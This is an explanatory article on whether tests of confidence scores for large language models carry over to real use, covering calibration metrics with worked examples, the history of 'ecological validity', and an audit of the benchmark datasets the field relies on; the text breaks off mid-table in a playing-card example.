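# Ecological validity of uncertainty quantification evaluations for large language models

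## How uncertainty estimates are tested, and what ecological validity means

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) for a large language model means estimating how likely the model's output is to be wrong, or how unsettled the matter is. A UQ method usually returns a confidence score, a number that represents the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers mostly test these methods on sets of questions with known answers. Ecological validity is the degree to which test results hold in the settings where people use the thing tested. For UQ, it depends on whether a method that identifies wrong answers to trivia questions also helps someone who asks a model about a rash, a contract or a broken boiler.

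Users want such a score because language models produce right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly. If one model's errors come with low confidence, a user can check those answers and rely on the rest, but if the other model sounds equally sure throughout, the user has to check every answer or accept one error in ten. Software can also act on a score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that decline to answer when confidence is low, revise an answer that the supplied documents may not support, ask the user to clarify, or review their reasoning. Researchers still cite helping users as their motive most often, according to an audit of 40 papers on UQ methods in *From Calibration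 to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also criticizes the field for rarely running studies with people.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest scores use the probability that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Long answers get small products whether or not they are true, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.71 in this example. This adjusts for length but not for wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the model divides probability between them. Token probabilities therefore mix doubt about phrasing with doubt about facts, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy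 deep learning* (2026) points out.

A second family of methods measures how far a model's answers agree in meaning. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation. In the version that Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023, a separate program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and the score is the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread. In its simplest form, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers name one city, two name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is 0. Some versions need only the text of the answers, so they work on models whose internals are closed. The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers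 agreed with one another and were all incorrect.

In that same example, the model's hidden state (the list of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer) did contain a sign of uncertainty. Trained probes are small classifiers that use the hidden state to predict whether the answer will be correct. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already graded for correctness. Related supervised methods keep the original score and learn a correction to it from graded answers.

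Verbalized confidence needs neither, because the user or developer asks the model to state how sure it is and the model replies with something like "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that, for models trained to follow instructions, these statements sometimes match actual accuracy better than token probabilities do, though they shift with the phrasing of the request.

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The developer chooses a coverage level, say 90%, and uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off at which the sets contain a correct answer that often. A large set indicates doubt. The coverage guarantee depends on later questions resembling those used to find the cut-off.

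Chatbot users see a model's text but not its token probabilities, so it matters which of these signals an evaluation tests. A good result for one signal is weak evidence about the other, because a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

### A standard evaluation, worked by hand

Nearly every test of a UQ method follows the same five steps. Here they are for an invented set of ten answers.

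1. Pick a dataset: ten general-knowledge questions with an answer key.
2. Generate answers: the model answers each question once.
3. Compute a score for each answer: the model states its confidence as a number.
4. Mark the answers: a correctness function (a rule, a program or a judge) labels each one right or wrong. Here a program compares each answer with the key.
5. Summarize the scores and labels with a metric.

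Suppose that the model gives only three different confidence levels:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Six of the ten answers are right, but the average confidence is 0.72, so the model is overconfident overall. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model would have zeros in the last column.

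Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = (4/10 × 0.15) + (4/10 × 0.20) + (2/10 × 0.10) = 0.16

ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With all ten in a single group, it is the difference between average confidence (0.72) and accuracy (0.60), or 0.12. Underconfidence in the low-confidence answers cancels part of the overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers seldom justify the grouping they use.

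AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and each pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two tie. Each of the three right answers at 0.9 outranks three wrong answers and ties with one, which gives 3.5 points each and 10.5 in total. Each of the two right answers at 0.7 outranks one and ties with two, which gives 2 points each and 4 in total. The right answer at 0.4 ties with one, for half a point. The sum is 15 out of 24, so AUROC is 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

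The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, a correct answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81. The ten contributions add up to 2.52, so the Brier score is 0.252. Almost a third of it comes from the one wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence.

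The metrics can disagree about which scores are better. Two changes to the invented set show how:

| Scores attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Each group's actual share right: 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

Writing 0.6 beside every answer brings ECE to zero and even improves the Brier score, but a user who sees 0.6 everywhere has no way to tell which answers to check. The last row corrects the numbers and keeps the useful part of the ranking, and it has the lowest Brier score of the three. This fits the property that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. (A developer would have to learn the correction from other questions. Here it comes from the same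 ten answers, which is cheating.)

Confidence scores also allow selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the model answers four questions and gets three right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. It also withholds six answers, three of them correct. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and ECE, AUROC and the Brier score don't measure either harm.

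Nobody in these five steps reads a score or acts on an answer, so the procedure is easy to run on any benchmark with an answer key. Even so, developers of the major models rarely run it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including recent GPT, Claude and Gemini releases, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

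### Three reasons for doubt

A low score can have different causes. One is epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more knowledge would remove. For example, a chatbot may not know when a village library closes on Saturdays, even though the hours are posted on the library door.

Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that remains because the information given does not settle the outcome or the question. Devic and colleagues use the example of two patients with identical symptoms, one of whom has the flu and the other an allergy. A model given only the symptoms can at best answer with a probability, however much medicine it has learned.

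Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or test a method and the data it is applied to in use. For example, a developer might tune a confidence score on carefully written exam questions and then release it to people who type half-sentences on a phone. The relation between score and accuracy found on the exam questions may no longer hold, and the score itself may not reveal the change.

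The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty moves with the information available. Give the doctor a nasal swab, and much of the doubt about the flu becomes a gap in knowledge that a laboratory can fill. Liang and colleagues take this point from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who defined the two kinds in 2021 only relative to a given set of inputs, outputs and candidate models. Once those are fixed, there is a formula that separates them:

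H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

Here x is the question, y the answer and θ the model's parameters. Consider a set of models that are all compatible with the same training data. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, called the aleatoric part. The second is how much the models' predictions differ from each other, called the epistemic part. Building such a set is infeasible for a large language model, because it has too many parameters and they are often not public. Several researchers also doubt that the classical split suits language models.

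Standard metrics do not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. If one of the ten invented questions had two defensible answers and the answer key listed only one, the metrics would score a confidence of 0.5 the same way whether it came from the question's ambiguity or from the model's ignorance.

### From Brunswik's cues to real-world tests

The term "ecological validity" comes from the psychology of perception, where it originally described cues, not the realism of experiments. The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly by using cues that are only probably right. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) give the example of a judge deciding on bail, who cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond but can learn about the defendant's age, the offence and ties to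 the community. The ecological validity of each cue is its correlation with absconding in the environment where the judge works.

A study by Brunswik shows how much such a figure depends on the environment. An assistant followed a university student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. One cue to an object's size is the size of its image on the retina. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, gives the correlation between the logarithms of object size and retinal image size as 0.70 over 93 situations. When objects smaller than 10 centimetres are excluded, the correlation drops to 0.14 over the remaining 59. The student's estimates stayed close to the measured sizes in both samples, with correlations of about 0.99 and 0.95.

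Brunswik concluded that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, a method he called representative design. He thought his colleagues took more care over sampling people. For example, he and a co-author had asked ten people for their impressions of 189 drawn faces. A later researcher checked the results with 247 people but only ten of the faces, then tested whether the findings held for real faces using one photograph for each drawing. Similarly, an evaluation that runs a dozen language models on one trivia set samples many models but only one kind of task.

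A confidence score is a cue in Brunswik's sense. The user cannot observe whether an answer is correct, so the score serves as a sign of correctness. In the ten invented answers, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.20. That correlation is specific to those general-knowledge questions, just as the 0.70 was specific to one student's surroundings, and it could be higher or lower for questions about tax or medication.

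Brunswik's scheme also includes the person's judgment. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* defines cue utilization as the correlation between a cue and someone's judgment. Achievement is the match between that judgment and the truth. Both can differ from the cue's correlation with the truth, because people may ignore an excellent cue or rely on a poor one, such as a confident tone. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all concern the relation between cue and truth, so an evaluation that uses only these metrics doesn't measure the user's achievement.

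By the 1970s researchers were calling a study ecologically valid if it took place in a natural setting with everyday activities. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner rejected that usage as scientifically unsound in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development* (1977), because it made validity depend on a study's location, regardless of the question under study. He defined a study as ecologically valid to the extent that the environment, as the subjects experience it, "has the properties it is supposed or assumed to have by the investigator". A laboratory is a good place to study how a small child behaves in a strange situation, because the laboratory is strange to the child, but a poor place to learn how families behave at home. In one set of studies he cites, infants were friendlier towards their fathers than towards their mothers at home, but the preference reversed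 in the laboratory.

A study fails on Bronfenbrenner's definition if participants are told to imagine that a medical decision matters to them but are in fact clicking through it for a fixed fee, even if its questions are medical. He also asked anyone who treats a laboratory result as representative of another setting to show that it is related to what happens there. He warned that whole patterns, as well as averages, may change between settings. For UQ, this would mean that the ranking of methods can change, which is worse for a developer choosing among them than a uniform drop in performance.

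Current writers mostly use "ecological validity" in the looser sense, to mean that results carry over to real settings. Devic and colleagues define it that way and cite Bronfenbrenner, although his definition was different. Psychologists have argued over this change in meaning for decades, and Dhami and colleagues regret it. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both the cue sense and the generalization sense, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. This argument is useful for thinking about confidence scores, because if a score tracks correctness on the test questions but not on users' questions, conclusions from the test will not carry over.

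Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, argue that "the real world" is not a setting, and that researchers should name the context they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people use the term "ecological validity" as a box to tick for their own work and a way to attack other people's. Both complaints are fair, and the remedy is to be specific. Instead of the vague claim that a benchmark "lacks ecological validity", a critic could make the testable claim that trivia results do not show how the score performs for nurses who check drug doses.

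Ecological validity, in the present-day sense, is the part of external validity that concerns the settings of actual use. External validity is whether a finding holds beyond the circumstances of the study, including for other people, tasks and situations. Construct validity is a separate concept: whether a measure reflects what it stands for, for instance whether a low ECE means the uncertainty estimates are useful.

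### Five faults in tests of language interfaces

UQ researchers now borrow a version of ecological validity from language technology research. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) examined benchmarks for systems that people instruct in ordinary language, for example to book a table or query a database. They found five common faults: synthetic language, artificial tasks, no involvement of prospective users, scripts and priming, and single-turn interaction.

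Synthetic language comes from a program that fills in templates, and it tends to be either very simple or barely readable. Artificial tasks are ones that nobody would ask a machine to do, such as a guessing game in which a player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. De Vries and colleagues consider such tasks suitable for trying out new ideas but not for making small improvements, because nobody can tell whether a small gain will carry over to an application. The same doubt applies to a UQ method that lowers ECE on a trivia set by 0.01.

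Their best evidence concerns datasets built without the people who would use the system. One well-known dataset of questions about images was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but sighted workers wrote the questions, under instructions to "stump this smart robot". A later project collected photographs and questions from blind people themselves. Their questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many had no answer because the photograph was blurred or showed the wrong thing. Models built for the earlier kind of question struggled with these. The blurred photographs matter most for UQ because they are the cases in which a user most needs a warning, and a dataset made from clear pictures has few of them.

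In a dataset of conversations about hotels and restaurants, the workers who played customers received written instructions and often copied the wording, so one "customer" asked for a place to dine "in the south that serves chinese". The script also limited a hotel search to two attempts. Single-turn benchmarks can avoid these problems, and some use questions that people typed into a search engine, but each question stands alone. In a small collection of conversations about a database, 36% of the questions depended on what had come before. Scoring for multi-turn benchmarks usually assumes that every earlier reply was correct, so it doesn't measure how a system handles its own mistakes.

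The paper is from 2020, and part of it is out of date. Few people then used language interfaces for serious work, and the paper recommended simulating the future system with a hidden human operator. Researchers can now study logs of real conversations. Synthetic language is also a minor issue for UQ, since people wrote most of the usual question sets. The lack of prospective users is as relevant as before, because someone who writes a trivia question already knows the answer and will never act on the model's reply.

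The five faults all concern data collection. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) use a broader list from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, who asked how closely a test matches its target in its materials, its context and the human responses it measures. Liao and Xiao argue that, for a benchmark, the criterion about human responses means the metric should reflect what matters to the system's users.

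### The chain from a test to a decision

Six things connect a test result in uncertainty quantification to a benefit for the user: the task, the kind of uncertainty, how answers are marked, the metric, the person and the outcome. For example, a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep the deposit because of a stained carpet, and it answers no, with 80% confidence.

That 80% may have been tested on trivia with one-line answers. Her question involves two kinds of uncertainty: the model may not know the local rule, and the result also depends on whether an arbitrator believes her photographs, which can't be determined from the rules. The answer is also harder to mark than one that can be compared with a key, because it could be right about the rule and wrong about the deadline for a claim. A metric such as ECE can show whether answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time,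 but not whether 80% is high enough for her to risk the fee for a hearing. As the person using the score, she may take it for near certainty or not notice it. The outcome is whether she gets her money back, and the score's uplift is how much better she does when shown the 80% than she would have done with the answer alone.

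## Which tasks the benchmarks use, and what people ask models to do

The tenant's question about her deposit has little in common with the questions researchers usually use to test confidence scores. Devic and colleagues audited 40 papers, dated 2021 to early 2025, to find out what those questions are. They found the papers through two surveys of UQ for language models. They included only methods whose developers wanted to help users make decisions, and left out methods meant to improve a model's reasoning or guide autonomous agents. They therefore judge the methods by a purpose the developers chose themselves.

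Devic and colleagues analysed 22 datasets, on the rule that at least two of the papers had to use a dataset for it to count:

| Kind of task | Datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NQ-Open, MMLU, TruthfulQA, SciQ, AmbigQA | 7 |
| Questions about supplied material | CoQA, WebQA | 2 |
| Commonsense, including whether one sentence follows from another | CommonsenseQA, SWAG, HellaSwag, MNLI, SNLI | 5 |
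| Medical questions | BioASQ, MedMCQA | 2 |
| Sentiment or topic of a short text | SST, IMDB, Yelp, AG News | 4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | GSM8K | 1 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | BIG-bench | 1 |

Of the 22 datasets, 17 are classified as question answering or commonsense reasoning. The first four rows of the table add up to 16, so the seventeenth is presumably BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Some datasets are used far more often than others. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, appears in at least 18 of the 40 papers.

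Fifteen of the 22 tasks are multiple choice, including classification tasks, in which the model picks a label such as "positive" or "negative" from a fixed list. People rarely give a chatbot the possible answers along with a question, and the format directly affects confidence. If a model can rule out two of four options but cannot choose between the other two, a confidence of 50% is reasonable. Without the options, it has to produce the candidates itself, and its best guess may be right much less than half the time. Some UQ methods also take the probabilities of the answer labels A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. They cannot do the same when a user asks for a letter to a landlord, because it could be written in any number of ways.

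### Four criteria for choosing a dataset

The audit adapts its criteria from Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, who were looking for datasets on which to test whether explanations of a model's output help people decide. In the version for UQ, a dataset should meet four conditions:

1. It has a meaningful connection to a real task for which someone might ask a language model for help.
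2. Its inputs are representative of what people would give the model in that task.
3. The task takes people notable effort, or they do it badly even with reasonable resources.
4. Something undesirable may happen as a result of a bad decision.

The original paper gives good examples of datasets that don't reflect what people ask models to do. One question in CommonsenseQA is "At the end of your meal what will a waiter do?", which nobody needs answered. Another dataset covers a useful task, checking health claims, but gives the model a professional fact-checker's report on each claim. This input is unrealistic because no such report exists for a claim that nobody has checked yet. A third dataset asks for the sentiment of laptop reviews that average 15 words. A person can read those faster than a model's verdict on them, so they never rely on the model.

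Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues applied their criteria to 53 datasets for research on explanations. Their counts make a useful comparison:

| Condition met | UQ datasets (of 22) | Explanation datasets (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Real task and realistic inputs | 5 | 30 |
| Effort or difficulty for people | 9 | 25 |
| All three | 2 | 17 |
| All three, and more than a minor risk of harm | 0 | 6 |

Different people made the two sets of judgments, so small differences mean little. The large gap is in the first row, where UQ datasets are much less likely than explanation datasets to involve something people would ask a model to do. The two kinds of dataset are about equally likely to be difficult for people.

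Six UQ datasets meet the first criterion. They appear to be Natural Questions, NQ-Open, WebQA, AG News, and the IMDB and Yelp reviews. WebQA fails the second criterion because its questions were designed to lead to answers that the question writers already knew. The reviews and news items are realistic, but they are excluded because people can classify them easily. Natural Questions and NQ-Open remain, but NQ-Open is derived from Natural Questions, so only one collection of questions meets the first three criteria, and no dataset meets the fourth.

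When Devic and colleagues adapted the criteria for their audit, they made the first one easier to meet. The original version requires an application with "people who seek model outputs and act on them", while theirs requires only that someone might want help. The stricter wording would suit UQ better, since a confidence score is supposed to affect what people do.

They also left out a fifth criterion, that the model should perform well enough to be worth consulting but not so well that it could work without human oversight. This matters a great deal for UQ because, if a model answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly, any measure of how well its confidence separates right from wrong answers depends on only 20 wrong ones. Whether a dataset meets the criterion also changes as models improve. When Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained a newer model to verify claims about contracts, its F1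 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) rose by 24.5 points over the best published result, and the task became worth sharing between a person and a model. On a task about the findings of clinical trials, the same model remained too weak to be worth consulting.

### TriviaQA, GSM8K and Natural Questions

Three popular datasets show how the criteria work in practice, and how much depends on who the user is supposed to be.

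TriviaQA fails the first criterion. People who ask trivia questions to settle an argument or finish a crossword lose almost nothing by getting a wrong answer, so a confidence score is of little use to them. Devic and colleagues go too far in arguing that the only person who would ask a trivia question without knowing the answer is a quiz contestant, who would not be allowed to use a language model. Quiz writers start from the answer and add clues until only that answer fits, since contestants would dispute anything looser. The tenant, who started from a stained carpet and a letter from her landlord, doesn't know whether her question has a single answer.

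GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren, each with a number as its answer. Devic and colleagues judge that it fails the effort criterion because most users can solve the problems easily. That is true of adults, but children also use models for homework, and tutoring or teaching accounts for about 10% of ChatGPT messages, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). GSM8K is closer to a real task for these children, but it is still a poor test of the help they need, because it checks the final number and they mostly need an explanation of the method. GSM8K also now falls short on the omitted fifth criterion, because leading models solve nearly all of its problems and leave few errors for a confidence score to detect.

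Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. It passes where TriviaQA does not because the people asking wanted to know the answers. It still fails the fourth criterion. A search log may well include questions about medicines or debts, but the dataset does not record what people planned to do with the answers or how serious a mistake would have been.

Natural Questions also covers only requests for factual information. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish this kind of information, which should be the same for everyone, from guidance tailored to one person. For example, a runner might ask for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, which are factual, or for a training plan that suits their fitness. Natural Questions can show how a confidence score performs on the qualifying times but not on the training plan. The plan has no single correct version, and it can be sensible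 in most respects and still injure the runner.

### Why researchers keep choosing these datasets

A program can mark a short factual answer such as "Canberra" by comparing it with an answer key, but marking a training plan takes a coach's judgement. Easy marking matters even more for UQ than for ordinary benchmarks, because testing a UQ method requires a right-or-wrong label for every answer, and supervised methods need further labelled answers for training. Methods that group sampled answers by meaning also work best on short answers. It is fairly clear that "10 cents" and "$0.10" agree, but two complaint letters can agree on the law and differ in tone, length and the sum demanded.

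Short answers also take little compute to generate. Devic and colleagues mention papers with test sets of around 2,000 questions. A method that samples ten answers to each question needs 20,000 answers, which is 100,000 tokens at five tokens per answer. If each answer were instead a 500-word letter, or about 670 tokens, the total would be more than 13 million tokens. Someone would then have to mark at least one letter per question, which would take 167 hours at five minutes per letter. A developer who wants to try six variants of a method before a conference deadline will probably choose questions with short answers.

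The other motive is comparison with earlier work. To show that a new method beats an old one, a developer has to run both on the same questions, and the questions already used to test the old method are the easiest to defend. Kuhn and colleagues tested their entropy of meanings on TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. At least six other papers in the audit use the same pair. Each choice is reasonable because it makes results comparable, but together these choices have let a decision made for one paper in 2023 shape much of the evidence about the whole family of methods.

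Researchers outside UQ do this too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking test items from whatever datasets were readily available. Another 27.0% did so in part, although the paper later gives 27.0% as the total for full and partial use. 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.

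Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are hard to see from the scores. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so results on AIME would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Marking methods also influence which tasks get tested. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some answers, which works only when the answers are short and definite.

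### What people ask models to do

Devic and colleagues compare benchmarks with real use by citing a 2024 analysis of WildChat, in which factual questions made up 6.3% of queries. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. The 6.3% figure is now dated, and WildChat's users were probably never typical. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classifies 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia, using categories that OpenAI developed for its own data. In 74.8% of them, the user wanted the model to produce something or carry out a task, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's worldwide data. Some of this difference may reflect Australian habits, but the mix of conversations in the collection has also changed a lot over time. The share about feelings, relationships and small talk was generally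 below 10% until late 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025.

Companies that run chatbots have much better data, though outsiders cannot check it in full. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. A United Nations University summary of the study puts seeking information at 24%, up from 14%. The 24% figure is about four times the WildChat figure for factual questions. The categories differ, but the comparison suggests that the audit's argument understates how often people want facts from a chatbot.

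Even so, about three-quarters of messages are something else. Newer OpenAI figures, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, put practical guidance at 28.8% and writing at 28.1%. Apart from some tasks in BIG-bench, none of the 22 datasets tests tailored advice, drafting or editing. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing messages ask the model to change text the user supplies, for instance by correcting or translating it. "80% confident" has no obvious meaning for an edited paragraph. It could mean confidence that the paragraph contains no errors, that it keeps the author's meaning, or that the author will like it.

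In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages that ask for a task or an output ("doing") is more than twice as high at work as outside it. Outside work, requests for information and clarification ("asking") remain the largest group. The figures show almost no overall shift towards doing, despite the report's title. Chatterji and colleagues put doing at 40% of messages, and the newer figure is 39.8%. Asking has fallen from 49% to 42.1%, while messages that only express views or feelings have risen from 11% to 18.1%. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), these data, which cover accounts that individuals manage, probably underrepresent business and technical use because they exclude company accounts and the coding product Codex.

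Independent evidence also supports this finding. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Over three years, the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow, and information-seeking declined only modestly. The participants were paid online workers, many of them students, so they do not represent their countries. They also used the chatbot in ways that global categories do not show, such as translating between Urdu and English in Pakistan and asking religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.

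People use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a different mix of tasks. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what the user took away from them. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. An explanation can resemble an answer to a benchmark question, but a report contains many claims, some of which may be wrong. In an earlier edition from January 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. By February their share had fallen to 19%, according to the March edition from Anthropic (2026). No small group of datasets could cover this range, so a developer has to decide which users a confidence score is for.

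Real conversations also tend to be longer when they matter more to the user. In the Australian conversations, exchanges about tutoring and about health or self-care averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. A benchmark question usually gives the model all the information it needs at the start, but someone asking about their health may not mention the decisive fact until their third message. A confidence score for the first reply would then apply to an incomplete version of the question.

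### Where the audit is open to dispute

The audit's counts depend on judgment, as the case of GSM8K shows. Experts often disagree on such judgments. When two members of the Oxford-led team reviewed the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues made some of their own judgments more repeatable by setting fixed rules, such as counting inputs that average up to 272 words, about a minute's reading, as requiring little effort. But they call their ratings of possible harm subjective. Another team could easily classify two or three of the 22 datasets differently. It would have to reclassify many more to overturn the main finding, since 20 of the 22 fail at least one of the first three criteria.

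The list of 22 also has gaps. It omits OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, although the audit's notes show it in five of the papers. It omits two other sets of school-level questions, ARC and SVAMP, which appear in three papers each. Adding these three would strengthen the criticism. But the list also omits WikiBio, which two papers used to test whether methods can detect false statements in generated biographies, a task with much longer answers.

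Requiring each dataset to appear in at least two papers also hides some variety, because datasets for unusual tasks tend to appear only once. At least eight of the 40 papers include translation, summarization, programming, instruction-following or longer factual texts. UQ researchers had therefore begun to test other tasks by early 2025, but they mostly used different datasets, which makes their methods hard to compare.

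The two medical datasets may deserve more credit than the audit gives them. Biomedical experts write BioASQ's questions to reflect what people in their field need to know, which is close to a real task with realistic inputs. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical school entrance exams. A doctor who acted on a wrong answer to some of these questions could harm a patient, so both datasets arguably meet the fourth criterion. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues judged harm similarly, by asking what could happen to people who act on an output and to people affected by the decision. One of the four datasets they recommend most highly covers clinical trial results.

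That credit should be limited, particularly for MedMCQA. An exam question includes the relevant findings and offers four options, one of which is correct, whereas a patient's message may leave out the one symptom that matters. Good results on MedMCQA show that a method can detect gaps in a model's medical knowledge, which a hospital would want to know about, but not that it can detect when a symptom is missing.

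The comparison with usage data also has a weakness, because how often people ask a question doesn't show how much harm a wrong answer could do. Uncertainty matters most when a mistake would do serious harm, and such questions may be a small share of usage. In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If one in a thousand concerned the dose of a medicine, that would be 2.6 million messages a day. A 2,000-question test set that followed the overall frequencies would contain about two such questions, too few for a reliable measurement.

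Published categories do not help much in finding questions where a wrong answer could do harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that "seeking information" can mean interpreting a symptom, checking a piece of celebrity trivia or clarifying a point of law. Even an accurate count of the category therefore does not show how many people a wrong answer would harm. Some evidence suggests that serious questions are common. Anthropic found that medical questions and requests for investment advice make up a larger share of conversations at weekends. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people's habits change, found that participants gradually moved on to more sensitive topics, including physical and mental health. In the Australian data, people asked about warranty disputes, tax and privacy law, where the right answer depends on local rules.

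A developer choosing test questions needs usage data to learn what people ask and how they phrase it, and a separate estimate of how much each kind of mistake would harm them. For a tenants' advice service, a few hundred real questions about deposits, repairs and evictions would be a better test than thousands of quiz questions, even if tenancy questions make up a tiny share of all chatbot use. Eviction questions might deserve a larger share of the test than they have of the service's messages, because a tenant who misses a deadline can lose her home.

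## Unclear questions, unsettled outcomes and changing users

A developer who collects real tenancy questions will be tempted to keep only those with one answer that a lawyer can confirm. Such a test set can measure little beyond how well a confidence score reflects gaps in the model's knowledge. On this test set, a model that knew every answer would be perfectly calibrated if it were 100% confident in each one.

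Many decisions also involve outcomes that the available information cannot settle. Devic and colleagues give the examples of an emergency clinician choosing a treatment when the records may not fully explain the patient's condition, and a bank deciding on a mortgage from a few facts such as income and credit score. A voter who wonders whether a rent cap will lower rents faces similar uncertainty. If 70% of applicants with the same file repay their loans, a model that gives one of them a 0.99 probability of repaying is overconfident, even if that person repays.

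Of the 22 datasets in the audit, only AmbigQA contains aleatoric uncertainty on purpose. In the others, it comes only from labelling mistakes, which later researchers often remove. Even AmbigQA is a doubtful case, because its ambiguous questions have several readings and a user could usually say which one they meant. Devic and colleagues add that researchers mostly use such data to test whether a model can find the right clarifying question, and seldom whether it can express the distribution of answers. If aleatoric uncertainty means uncertainty that asking the user could not remove, the number of datasets that include it on purpose may be closer to zero.

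This gap also affects methods meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) describes separate estimators for several sources of uncertainty and checks how well each predicts errors on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The aleatoric estimator gave weaker signals, probably because the questions were short and clear. These datasets contain little aleatoric uncertainty to detect, so the results don't show whether the estimator is good.

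### How a score confuses different kinds of doubt

Suppose that a researcher asks a model three questions about playing cards, samples twelve answers to each and calculates the entropy of their meanings. The results are invented:

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the suits in a standard pack. | Three of each suit | 1.39 | All twelve |
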